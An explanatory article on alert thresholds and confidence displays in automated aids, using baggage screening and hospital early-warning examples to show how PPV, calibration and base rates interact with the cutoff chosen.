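# Confidence displays and alert thresholds in automated aids: matching stated reliability to actual accuracy

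## What an automated aid tells its user, and how its accuracy is measured

An automated aid is a system that judges whether some event is present and advises a person, who makes the final decision. Examples include airport scanners that mark suspicious bags, hospital monitors that warn of a deteriorating patient and cockpit displays that warn of converging aircraft. Most aids reduce the evidence in each case to a score and alert the user only if the score is above a set value, the alert threshold. Many also show how likely they are to be right, using a percentage, a word such as "likely" or a colour. This indication is the aid's stated reliability. Designers choose both the threshold and the stated reliability, and researchers in human factors, statistics and machine learning have studied how the two affect the user.

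Explosives detection for cabin baggage shows the whole sequence. As a bag passes through the X-ray machine, the detector scores how closely the material inside resembles an explosive. If the score passes the threshold, a red frame appears around the suspect area on the screener's monitor. The screener inspects the image, decides whether the frame marks a real threat, and either clears the bag or sends it to secondary search, where a second screener tests it for traces of explosive or opens it. (An airport can also send every alerted bag straight to secondary search, in which case the first screener's opinion of the alert no longer matters.)

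Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, simulated such a detector and analysed the decisions of 99 professional screeners. The screeners had 15 seconds per image to click "OK" or "NOT OK". Each judged 534 bags, 64 of which held a bomb. X-ray experts placed the red frames by hand so that the simulated aid would perform about as well as machines in service.

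### Four outcomes and five measures

An aid that can only alert or stay silent has two ways of being right and two ways of being wrong. An alert for a real event is a hit, and an alert without one is a false alarm. Silence in the face of a real event is a miss, and silence when nothing is there is a correct silence, which the technical literature calls a correct rejection. The counts for the simulated detector were these:

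| | Bomb in the bag | No bomb in the bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid alerts | 48 hits | 32 false alarms | 80 |
| Aid stays silent | 16 misses | 438 correct silences | 454 |
| Total | 64 | 470 | 534 |

For two of the three groups of screeners, some of the 32 false alarms were for bags that held a gun or a knife outside the red frame. The screeners were right to stop these bags, but the alarms still count as false because this detector is meant to detect explosives.

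The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event is present (here 64 of 534, or 12%). Five other measures can also be calculated from the table.

| Measure | What it counts | Value for this aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Share of real events for which the aid alerts | 48 of 64, 75% |
| False alarm rate | Share of non-events for which the aid alerts | 32 of 470, 7% |
| Overall accuracy | Share of all outputs, alerts and silences together, that are right | 486 of 534, 91% |
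| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of alerts that are right | 48 of 80, 60% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of silences that are right | 438 of 454, 96% |

The hit rate and false alarm rate describe how often the aid flags bags that do and don't hold bombs, but nobody at the checkpoint knows yet which bags those are. PPV and NPV give the probability that the aid is right based on what the screener can see, which is whether there is a red frame. Huegli and colleagues told their screeners the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate before the test. The probability that a bag with a red frame held a bomb was 60%, but to work that out from the two rates, a screener also had to know how many of the bags held bombs.

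Discrimination is how well the detector's score separates events from non-events, regardless of the threshold. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from background noise, measures it by d′ ("d-prime"). The usual model draws the scores of non-events and the scores of events as two bell curves of equal width on one line, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the baggage aid, d′ is 0.67 − (−1.49), or about 2.2. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) puts near-perfect performance at about 5. In this model, moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false alarm rate together but does not change d′.

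### What "90% reliable" can mean

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the baggage aid as 60%, 75%, 91% or 96% reliable, depending on which measure in the table it used. Researchers have also used "reliable" for different measures, so anyone comparing their results has to check which one they meant.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe called a conflict alert for pilots "75% reliable", meaning that it was correct in 75% of encounters (36 hits and 24 correct silences out of 80). Other measures would have given similar figures. Because the aid made 10 misses and 10 false alarms, and somewhat more than half of the encounters were real conflicts, its hit rate, positive predictive value and negative predictive value all lay between 71% and 78%. Laboratory studies often use balanced designs of this kind, which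 makes it easy to overlook that "reliable" could refer to any of these measures.

The choice of reliability measure matters most when a system makes one kind of error more than the other. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, defined reliability as the hit rate, the share of critical events that the alarm system flagged. Their least reliable system had a hit rate of 68.75%, but it erred only by missing events, so a user could believe every alarm it gave. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, used "alarm reliability" for positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, and compared five systems at levels from 0.10 to 0.90. All five had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, and only the base rate differed, from 0.05 to 0.8. These rates imply that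 the "0.90" system was right in about 76% of all its outputs, but in fewer than half of the cases where it gave no alarm. They also imply that the "0.10" system was right about 61% of the time overall, even though nearly all its alarms were false.

Overall accuracy can also mislead when events are rare. In the Huegli experiment, a device that never alerted would have classified 88% of the bags correctly, only three percentage points below the working detector, but it would have found no bombs. In an earlier study of 122 screeners, *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, an overlapping team (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) varied overall accuracy, d′ and PPV, and concluded that d′ and PPV together describe an aid better than accuracy alone. This seems right, since d′ measures how well the technology distinguishes targets from non-targets, and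 PPV measures how far the person receiving an alert can rely on it.

Forecasters use "reliability" differently, as a measure of error on which zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible value. A forecaster with a reliability of 0.9 would be almost completely certain and almost always wrong. The measure comes from the standard breakdown of forecasting scores, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 and which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies to human judgments.

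### Calibration and discrimination

The measures so far describe an aid's record over many cases. When an aid shows a percentage beside each case, the test of those percentages is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an aid is calibrated, an event is present in 70% of the cases to which it gives 70%, and the same holds for every other value it displays. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, write this condition as E[y | P(x) = p] = p, where P(x) is the stated probability for case x and y is 1 if the event is present and 0 if it is absent.

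They also explain what a user gains from perfect calibration. Suppose a user knows the loss from each kind of mistake, treats the displayed probability as true, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. If the display is perfectly calibrated, the user's average loss will equal the loss they expected. No rule for reinterpreting the numbers, such as reading every 80% as 60%, would lower that average. Both guarantees hold however large the loss from each kind of mistake. Gopalan and colleagues add that perfect calibration is an ideal that no real predictor can be expected to reach.

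A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) illustrates this with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains half the time. One always gives a 50% chance of rain, while the other gives only 0% or 100% and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first is useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

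The same thing can happen at the checkpoint. Suppose the baggage aid displayed "12%" beside every bag. Since 12% of the bags held bombs, the display would be calibrated, and it would give the screener no reason to look harder at one bag than at another. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives a formula that separates the two properties, with f for the stated probability and Y for the outcome:

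mean squared error = Var[Y] − Var(E[Y | f]) + E[(f − E[Y | f])²]

Var[Y] depends only on the base rate, which the designer cannot change. The subtracted term, Var(E[Y | f]), is sharpness, or how much the true frequency of events varies between displayed values. Other authors call it resolution or use the closely related term refinement. The last term is calibration error. The table below applies the formula to three displays that the baggage aid might show, using the counts from the experiment.

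| Display | On the 80 alerted bags | On the 454 silent bags | Sharpness | Calibration error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate on every bag | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| True frequencies | 60% | 3.5% | 0.041 | 0 | 0.065 |
| Overstated alerts | 95% | 3.5% | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.083 |

The overstated display ranks the same 80 bags above the same 454 as the true one, so it separates them exactly as well, and a screener who cared only about which bags to inspect first would lose nothing. A screener who took the 95% literally would be badly misled. The overstated display still has a lower mean squared error than one that shows the base rate for every bag, so a good overall score does not prove that the stated numbers are true. A calibration error of zero does not prove that they are useful either, because the base-rate display achieves it while giving every bag the same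 number.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that calibration and informativeness conflict to some extent, because more informative predictions are harder to keep calibrated.

### Compliance, reliance and trust

An aid's value depends on how its user responds to it. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a simulated production task with a warning light. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. Meyer suggested from these results that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, an idea he developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. The two dimensions are compliance, which is acting when the aid alerts, and reliance, which is refraining from action when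 the aid is silent.

A screener complies fully with the aid by sending every framed bag to secondary search, and relies on it fully by clearing every unframed bag after a glance. A screener can do one without the other, and often should, because false alarms make alerts less useful, and misses make it less safe to trust the absence of one. In the Huegli experiment, the aid missed a quarter of the bombs, but screeners working with it found 90% to 93% of all the bombs. They could only have done this by searching the unframed bags themselves.

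Compliance can be hard to measure. Huegli and colleagues counted the share of alerted images on which the screener marked the framed area as a threat, whether or not the alert was right. This count does not separate screeners who followed the aid from those who saw the bomb unaided and would have stopped the bag anyway. This is less of a problem when users have no other information, as in the Wiczorek and Manzey experiment, where participants saw a red or green light and could not check it.

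Over-trust is depending on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, and under-trust is depending on it less. Human factors researchers call the resulting behaviours misuse and disuse. One yardstick, which Schuler takes from work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, counts it as a mistake to distrust an aid that is more accurate than the unaided person, or to trust one that is less accurate. This is a sensible start, but it treats the aid as having a single accuracy. A screener who applied the baggage aid's 91% to every output would expect about 73 of the 80 alerts to be right, when 48 were, and about 41 of the bags without an alert to contain a bomb, when 16 did. The screener would over-trust the alerts and under-trust the absence of an alert, even though the 91% figure is correct. The consequences of an error also matter, since acting on an alert that is right 60% of the time may be sensible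 when the alternative is a bomb on an aircraft.

The feeling of trust is distinct from either behaviour. In the Huegli experiment, the three groups complied with false alerts at different rates, but their trust ratings did not differ.

### Where the subject comes from

Psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to describe how a single observer makes decisions from uncertain evidence. Pollack and Madans extended it to combinations of detectors in 1964. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed cockpits, automated factories and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human one. They modelled the two as a single detection system, in which machine and person watch the same process through separate noisy channels whose errors partly coincide. Designers at the time usually set the alert threshold to optimise the automatic monitor's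 own detection and false alarm rates. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair, because the pair's performance depends heavily on how the person divides attention between the alerts and other work.

Research on stated probabilities began separately, in weather forecasting and statistics, and machine learning researchers later adopted it. A trained classifier gives each case a score, which engineers often have to correct before anyone can read it as a probability. Platt scaling passes the scores through an S-shaped curve fitted to past outcomes. Isotonic regression instead fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. Both methods keep the cases in the same order, apart from ties, so they can repair calibration but do little for discrimination. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) notes how much effort has gone into reducing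 calibration error. It describes refinement error, the part of the loss that reflects poor discrimination, as not well known and, like calibration error, hard to estimate.

The designer of a modern aid draws on both traditions, setting a threshold for alerts and displaying a confidence figure beside each alert that passes it. Different teams may well handle these two tasks. Can the designer choose the threshold first, based on the consequences of misses and false alarms, and set the displayed confidence afterwards? Or can the designer calibrate the confidence first and then set the threshold to suit the workload?

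## How the alert threshold changes the chance that an alert is right

Moving the alert threshold changes how often an aid's alerts are right, even if the detector stays the same. How much it changes depends on how well the aid's score separates events from non-events and on how common the event is. A hypothetical aid with round numbers shows how these two factors combine.

### Two overlapping bell curves

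In the signal detection model, let the bell curve of non-event scores peak at 0, so that the curve of event scores peaks at d′. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. The hit rate is the share of the event curve that lies to the right of the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of the non-event curve that lies there. With t for the threshold and Φ for the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point, the two rates are:

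hit rate = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

A higher alert threshold reduces both correct alerts and false alarms. OpenAnesthesia's *Clinical alarms and alarm fatigue* describes the same tradeoff in patient monitors, where a stricter criterion gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

The example aid has a d′ of 2, slightly below the baggage detector's 2.2, and the event is present in 5% of cases. Real scores rarely form two perfect bell curves of equal width, as the model assumes, so the percentages below are exact only for the model. The general pattern holds for any score where a higher value always means the event is more likely.

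### From hit rate to PPV

Write π for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate. Hits then make up a share πH of all cases, and false alarms make up a share (1 − π)F. Alerts consist of these two groups and nothing else, so:

PPV = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

The same reasoning for silences gives:

NPV = (1 − π)(1 − F) / ((1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − H))

Both are applications of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. The first is easier to use when written in odds:

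PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × H / F

The first factor on the right is the odds of an event before the aid gives any output. The second, the likelihood ratio of an alert, is how many times more likely the aid is to alert when there is an event than when there isn't. For the baggage detector, the odds before an alert were 64 to 470 and the likelihood ratio was about 11. Their product is 1.5, which is the ratio of the 48 hits to the 32 false alarms in the experiment.

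The next table applies the formulas to 10,000 cases from the example aid, of which 500 are events.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 467 | 421 | 250 |
| False alarms | 2,931 | 1,507 | 216 |
| Total alerts | 3,398 | 1,928 | 466 |
| Hit rate | 93% | 84% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 31% | 16% | 2.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 84% | 95% |
| PPV | 14% | 22% | 54% |
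| NPV | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% |

The aid's d′ is 2 in every column, but every percentage differs between columns. A manufacturer might ship this aid with the threshold at 2 and label it "54% of alerts are right." If a hospital then lowers the threshold to 1 to catch more events, the label becomes false because only 22% of alerts are now right.

The best threshold also depends on the measure. Among the thresholds compared, PPV and overall accuracy are highest at 2, while the hit rate and NPV are highest at 0.5. Overall accuracy is again a poor guide, because an aid that never alerts is 95.0% accurate, nearly the same as the 95.3% at threshold 2. Accuracy peaks at about 96% with a threshold of 2.47, where the aid misses 68% of events.

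Raising the threshold further brings PPV close to 100%. At a threshold of 4, PPV is 97%, but the aid finds only about 2% of events. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which analyses systems that flag people as suspects, makes the same observation and calls the limit mainly theoretical, because the share of people flagged also falls towards zero.

Hospital data show a similar tradeoff between the share of events detected and PPV, the share of alerts that are right. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* reports results for one model at a series of cutoffs. At the lowest cutoff, the model identified 74% of the patients who deteriorated within six hours, with a PPV of 13%. A higher cutoff raised PPV to 41% but reduced the share of deteriorations identified to 29%. The Epic Deterioration Index, the best of the existing early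 warning scores in the comparison, identified 51% with a PPV of 14%. Its PPV was close to the new model's at the lowest cutoff, so the difference in discrimination appeared almost entirely in the share of deteriorations identified.

A single measure of discrimination doesn't show this trade-off. The most common one in medicine is the area under the curve (AUC), also called the C-statistic, which is the probability that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. Like d′, it doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* recommends reporting the hit rate, which measures the benefit of early detection, together with a measure of the burden on staff, such as PPV, the rate of alerts, or the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one event. This last number is 1 divided by PPV, so for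 the example aid it is about seven at the lowest threshold and about two at the highest.

### Rare events

The example so far assumes a base rate of one event in 20 cases. If the base rate falls to one in 100, PPV falls at all three thresholds, even though the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV at a base rate of 5% | 14% | 22% | 54% |
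| PPV at a base rate of 1% | 3% | 5% | 18% |

The designer would have to raise the threshold to about 3 to bring PPV back to 54%, and the aid would then catch only 16% of events. NPV moves in the opposite direction from PPV and is above 99% at all three thresholds, mostly because events are so rare.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, examined this problem in car alarms that warn of an impending crash. By then, engineers had cheap, reliable radars and accurate detection algorithms for particular kinds of crash, such as rear-end collisions. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted that such systems could combine a high hit rate with a low false alarm rate, but argued that most alarms would still be false because drivers are so rarely about to collide with anything. Harmless situations so outnumber emergencies that even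 a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

According to the odds formula, half of all alerts are right when the likelihood ratio equals the odds against the event, so rarer events require a higher ratio. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, the aid must be 999 times as likely to alert in a dangerous situation as in a safe one. With a hit rate of 90%, that requires a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. The baggage detector had a false alarm rate of 7%, and its PPV was 60% only because the experimenters put bombs in 12% of the bags. With one bomb in every 1,000 bags, about 1% of its alerts would be right.

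Wickens and Colcombe observed that a low base rate produces even more false alarms when designers must also keep misses low, because they can't raise the alert threshold to compensate.

Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, explained the problem to managers of American defence and homeland security programmes using an imaginary air cargo screener. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The screener alerts for 90 of these and for 500 of the 10,000 harmless items, so its hit rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%. Its d′ of about 2.9 is clearly better than the baggage detector's, but only 90 of its 590 alerts, or 15%, are right. Cazares describes this as a difference of viewpoint, because developers judge the system by its hit rate and false alarm rate, which look good, while operators judge it by its alerts, which are mostly false.

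*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) found that major validation studies of the tools courts use to assess defendants before trial typically report AUC but rarely report PPV at the threshold in use. Readers can therefore learn that a tool ranks people fairly well without learning what share of those marked "high risk" go on to commit violence.

Laboratory experiments can give the opposite impression, because experimenters choose the share of false alarms directly. *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance* (Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues, 2007), a driving simulator study, defined alarm reliability as the ratio of true alarms to false ones. Drivers received 24 true warnings and 8 false ones in the high-reliability condition, and 8 true and 24 false in the low-reliability condition, so PPV was 75% or 25%. At a base rate of 1%, the example aid's PPV is below 25% at all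 three thresholds.

A designer who can't improve the detector can sometimes raise the base rate instead. Cazares proposes putting two systems in series, so that the 590 cargo items that trigger the first detector go on to a second, more complex and expensive one with a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 4%. The second detector alerts for 88 of the 90 threats among them and 20 of the 500 harmless items, which gives a PPV of 81%. It is better than the first detector, but most of the gain comes from the higher base rate, since 15% of the items it examines hold a threat. If it screened all 10,100 items alone, only about 20% of its alerts would be right. The two detectors together miss 12 threats, two more than the first would miss alone. The calculation assumes that the second detector is as accurate on items the first one got wrong as on any others, which may be optimistic if both respond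 to the same features.

The base rate also depends on what counts as one case. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that scores cardiac intensive care patients every five minutes, and 4.4% of these windows counted as events. An earlier version made its predictions per admission, for a general intensive care population, with an event rate of 12.6%. Boulanger warns against comparing the two versions' performance figures. Some systems have no natural unit. Cazares points out that nobody can calculate a false alarm rate or NPV for a detector that sweeps a stretch of ground, because the places without a mine can't be counted. Developers of these systems usually report false alarms per hour or per square metre instead, and a user cannot work out the base rate from those figures.

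### Choosing the cutoff from the costs of errors

None of the measures so far can settle where the threshold should be, because the answer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let a be the cost of a false alarm and b the cost of a miss, and treat correct outputs as free. If a case has probability p of being an event, alerting costs (1 − p)a on average, and staying silent costs pb. Alerting is at least as cheap when

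(1 − p)a ≤ pb, which rearranges to p ≥ a / (a + b).

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the cutoff is 1/20, or 5%. The rule still holds when correct outputs also have a downside, such as an inspection after every alert, as long as a and b stand for how much worse the wrong output is than the right one.

The derivation assumes that p is the true probability for each case, which an aid's designer can rarely know. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, proved that when cases are so varied that hardly any recur, no test on a validation sample can reliably confirm that a model's probabilities are close to the true ones. They also proved that the rule doesn't require the true probabilities. If the score is calibrated and the decision depends only on the score,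 alerting whenever the score is at least a/(a + b) gives the lowest expected loss. The result therefore covers the aid's choice of whether to alert, but not the final decision of a screener who can also see the X-ray image.

In the bell-curve model, the designer can convert the probability cutoff into a threshold on the raw score:

t = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − π)a / (πb)]

For the example aid, with a base rate of 5% and misses 19 times as bad as false alarms, t is exactly 1. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 19, the weighted total of errors over 10,000 cases is about 3,010 at threshold 1, 3,570 at threshold 0.5 and 4,970 at threshold 2, even though threshold 2 has by far the highest overall accuracy. The total would be 9,500 if the aid either never alerted or always did.

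Under this formula, the probability cutoff stays at 5% when the base rate changes, because it depends only on the costs. The threshold on the raw score does have to change. If the base rate falls to 1%, it has to rise from 1 to about 1.8, because the same score now means a lower probability of an event. If it stayed at 1, the aid would alert for cases with a 1% chance of being events.

In practice the two costs are hard to determine. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that a collision warning with a lower threshold sounds earlier, so it gives the driver more time to avoid a real hazard but also more unnecessary alerts. The value of a hit therefore changes with the threshold. The cost of a false alarm may change too, if a long run of them makes users slower to act on the next true alert.

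### The average alert and the marginal alert

PPV describes the average alert. The cost rule concerns the marginal alert, meaning a case that only just reaches the threshold, and this is always less likely to be an event than the average alert. In the bell-curve model, the odds that a case with score x is an event are

π / (1 − π) × exp(d′x − d′²/2).

The table below compares the two thresholds for the example aid at a base rate of 5%. The last column gives the ratio of costs for which each threshold is cheapest.

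| Threshold | Average alert is right (PPV) | Case exactly at the threshold is an event | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9% | 52 |
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 19 |
| 2 | 54% | 28% | 2.6 |

At threshold 2, alerts are right 54% of the time, but a case exactly at the threshold is an event only 28% of the time. The 54% figure is higher because it averages over all alerts, including cases far above the threshold, which are nearly certain to be events.

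A designer who compares PPV with the break-even probability can set the threshold far too low. For the designer who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 5%. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 would add 1,470 alerts per 10,000 cases, of which only 46, or 3%, would be right, so the change would do more harm than good. PPV at a threshold of 1 is 22%, which could mislead the designer into making the change anyway. If the designer kept lowering the threshold until PPV fell to 5%, the aid would alert for every case, because 5% is the base rate.

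Loosening an alert rule can add far more false alerts than useful ones, as data from a geriatric hospital ward show. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compared two rules for alerting staff. The first alerted when a patient's total score reached 5, and the second also alerted when any single vital sign scored 3. In a ward of 24 beds, the second rule detected about 0.1 more events a day and produced about 1.5 more alerts. Staff would have to respond to roughly 14 extra alerts for each extra event detected, and 13 of them would be false. Whether that is too many depends on how the harm of an undetected deterioration compares with the burden of 13 unnecessary checks, so it can't be judged from the PPV of either rule alone.

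The same relation gives a check on any score presented as a probability. If the score is calibrated, PPV can't be lower than the cutoff, because cases at each score above the cutoff have events at least that often. The hospital model in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* fails this check. With the cutoff on its "predicted probability" at 0.8, only 18% of alerts preceded a deterioration within three hours. The score was still useful for ranking patients, but a score of 0.8 did not mean an 80% chance of deterioration in that period.

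### Why a good aid alerts for improbable events

Whenever a miss does more harm than a false alarm, the best cutoff is below 50%, so the aid should alert for some cases that are probably not events. Gao and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, where a false positive leads to further tests and a false negative can be fatal. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the aid should alert when the probability of an event reaches about 1%.

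Most alerts can concern cases that are probably harmless. For the example aid, a case is more likely than not to be an event only if its score is above 2.47. With the threshold at 1, about 12% of alerts are for cases above that score, and the other 88% are for cases that are probably harmless. Raising the threshold to 2.47 would make the alerts look more sensible, but the aid would find only 32% of events. If a miss is weighted 19 times as heavily as a false alarm, the weighted total of errors would more than double.

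Calibrated probabilities above 50% are even rarer when an aid discriminates less well. Boulanger reports an AUC of 0.816 for the intensive care system, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3 if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. At an event rate of 4.4%, such a system would give a probability above 50% to fewer than 4% of the windows that counted as events, so an aid that alerted only above 50% would almost never alert.

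This complicates a display of "confidence". Many classifiers choose the more likely of two answers and report its probability, so their stated confidence never falls below 50%. A user familiar with such systems will expect an alert to mean "an event is present" and the percentage beside it to show how sure the aid is.

A case that scores 1.5 on the example aid has a 13% probability of being an event. This is above the 5% cutoff, so the aid alerts. If the display shows "confidence 13%", the user may conclude that the aid has malfunctioned or that the alert is safe to ignore. If the display instead shows confidence in the more likely answer, "no event, 87%" will appear next to an alert. Silent cases never produce this conflict, because the probability of "no event" is above 95% in each of them. A user who ranked the aid's outputs by stated confidence would therefore put every silent case above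 this alert, even though the alert is the output that calls for action.

Both displays are calibrated, and the threshold is right given the harms of misses and false alarms. The displays conflict because the percentage is the probability that an event is present, while the alert means that this probability is high enough to make the case worth checking.

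## When a calibrated confidence score stays true after a threshold is applied

A label such as "54% of alerts are right" becomes false when the designer moves the threshold. A display that gives each case its own probability can avoid this problem. If the probabilities are calibrated and whether the aid alerts depends only on the displayed probability, every displayed figure stays true wherever the threshold is set. This is the strongest argument for letting one team choose the threshold while another calibrates the display.

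### Why a cut on the score leaves the display true

Let f be the displayed probability, Y the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none) and c the cutoff at or above which the aid alerts. If the display is calibrated, E[Y | f = s] = s for every displayed value s, so for any s at or above c:

E[Y | f = s, alert] = E[Y | f = s] = s

PPV = E[Y | f ≥ c] = E[f | f ≥ c]

With a cutoff of 20%, a calibrated aid alerts for every case it displays at 30%, so 30% of those alerts are events. The same reasoning applies at every score above the cutoff, so PPV equals the average displayed probability among alerts. Likewise, the average displayed probability among silent cases equals the share of them that are events, or 1 − NPV.

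*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) derives the same formula for any selection rule that depends only on the score, including one with a random element. It also covers imperfect calibration. If no displayed value is off by more than ε, PPV differs from the average displayed probability by at most ε.

For the example aid from the previous section, with a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 5%, a case with a raw score of 1.5 has a 13% probability of being an event. The display shows 13% whether the alert threshold is 0.5 or 1. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 reduces PPV from 22% to 14%, but the displayed confidence scores remain correct.

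### How the displayed figure becomes false

The proof requires a separate figure for each score, so it does not cover a display that uses one figure or colour for a range of scores. Suppose the example aid shows red for scores above 2 and amber for scores between the threshold and 2. The red alerts are right 54% of the time at any threshold up to 2. The amber alerts are right 12% of the time when the threshold is 1, but only 7% when it is 0.5, because the amber band then includes 1,470 weaker cases per 10,000. If the designer gives those cases their own band, labelled 3%, the amber figure stays at 12%. The figures on a banded display therefore stay accurate when the threshold moves from one band edge to another, but not when it moves to a point inside a band.

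A filter that uses information other than the score can make even a case-by-case display false. Suppose hospital software suppresses alerts for patients whom a nurse has visited in the past ten minutes, and half the patients displayed at 30% have had such a visit. Because nurses tend to visit patients who look unwell, 45% of that half deteriorate, compared with 15% of the other half. The display is calibrated over all these patients, but the 30% alerts that remain after suppression are right only 15% of the time.

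Filtering out some cases can also make a displayed confidence score match actual accuracy. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that shows 70% confidence both for cases it gets right 99% of the time and for cases it gets right 70% of the time. Rejecting the easier cases would make the 70% figure correct but lower the classifier's accuracy.

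The usual test of calibration, a reliability diagram, cannot show whether scores will stay calibrated after a filter is applied. The diagram groups cases by displayed probability and plots the observed frequency in each group. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) explains that overconfidence in some cases can cancel out underconfidence in others with the same score, which makes the scores look calibrated on the diagram. The hospital's diagram would show perfect calibration at 30%.

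Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give a similar example of a disease predictor that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a particular medical history. They describe a stronger condition, multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of subgroups. If "not recently visited" were one of those subgroups, the displayed probabilities would stay calibrated after the filter was applied. The designer would have to know about the filter in advance or include that subgroup by luck.

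A change in the base rate affects every figure on the display. If the scores of events and of non-events keep their distributions and only the base rate changes, the correction is:

true odds = displayed odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

For the example aid, a fall in the base rate from 5% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 0.19, so a displayed 30% corresponds to an actual probability of about 8%. A designer who knows the new base rate can correct every displayed score with this formula, regardless of the threshold. Other changes are harder to correct, since a new hospital may have different patients and scanners as well as a different share of sick people.

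The remaining exception is a score that is calibrated on average but wrong near the cutoff. The table shows a hypothetical aid that displays only three values. Its cutoff is 0.20, which suits a user for whom a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

| Displayed probability | Cases | Events implied by the display | Actual events | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (silent) | 9,500 | 190 | 190 | 0.02 |
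| 0.30 (alert) | 200 | 60 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 (alert) | 300 | 210 | 240 | 0.80 |

The aid alerts for the 200 cases displayed at 0.30, although their true frequency of 0.15 is below the cutoff. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4, alerting for these cases produces a total loss of 170, while staying silent would produce 120. A user who believed the display would expect losses of 140 from alerting and 240 from silence, and would wrongly conclude that alerting is much better.

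An error of the same size elsewhere might not change any decision. If the aid displayed 0.60 for cases with a true frequency of 0.45, alerting would be right at either value, but the user would still be misinformed.

Comparing averages does not reveal the problem. The displayed probabilities imply 460 events in total, which matches the actual number. They also imply that 54% of the 500 alerts are right, which matches the PPV. A hospital that compared the average displayed probability among alerts with PPV would find perfect agreement, even though 40% of its alerts were for cases below its own cutoff.

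### Expected calibration error

The most common summary of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the displayed probability and the true frequency at that probability:

ECE = E| E[Y | f] − f |

The formula takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging, so errors at different displayed values cannot cancel out. For the aid in the table, ECE is 0.02 × 0.15 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.006. It is this small because the 9,500 silent cases, which make up 95% of the average, have no error. Over the 500 alerts alone, the average gap is 0.12, or 20 times as large. ECE will understate the gap among alerts in this way whenever events are rare and the aid is accurate about the many obviously harmless cases.

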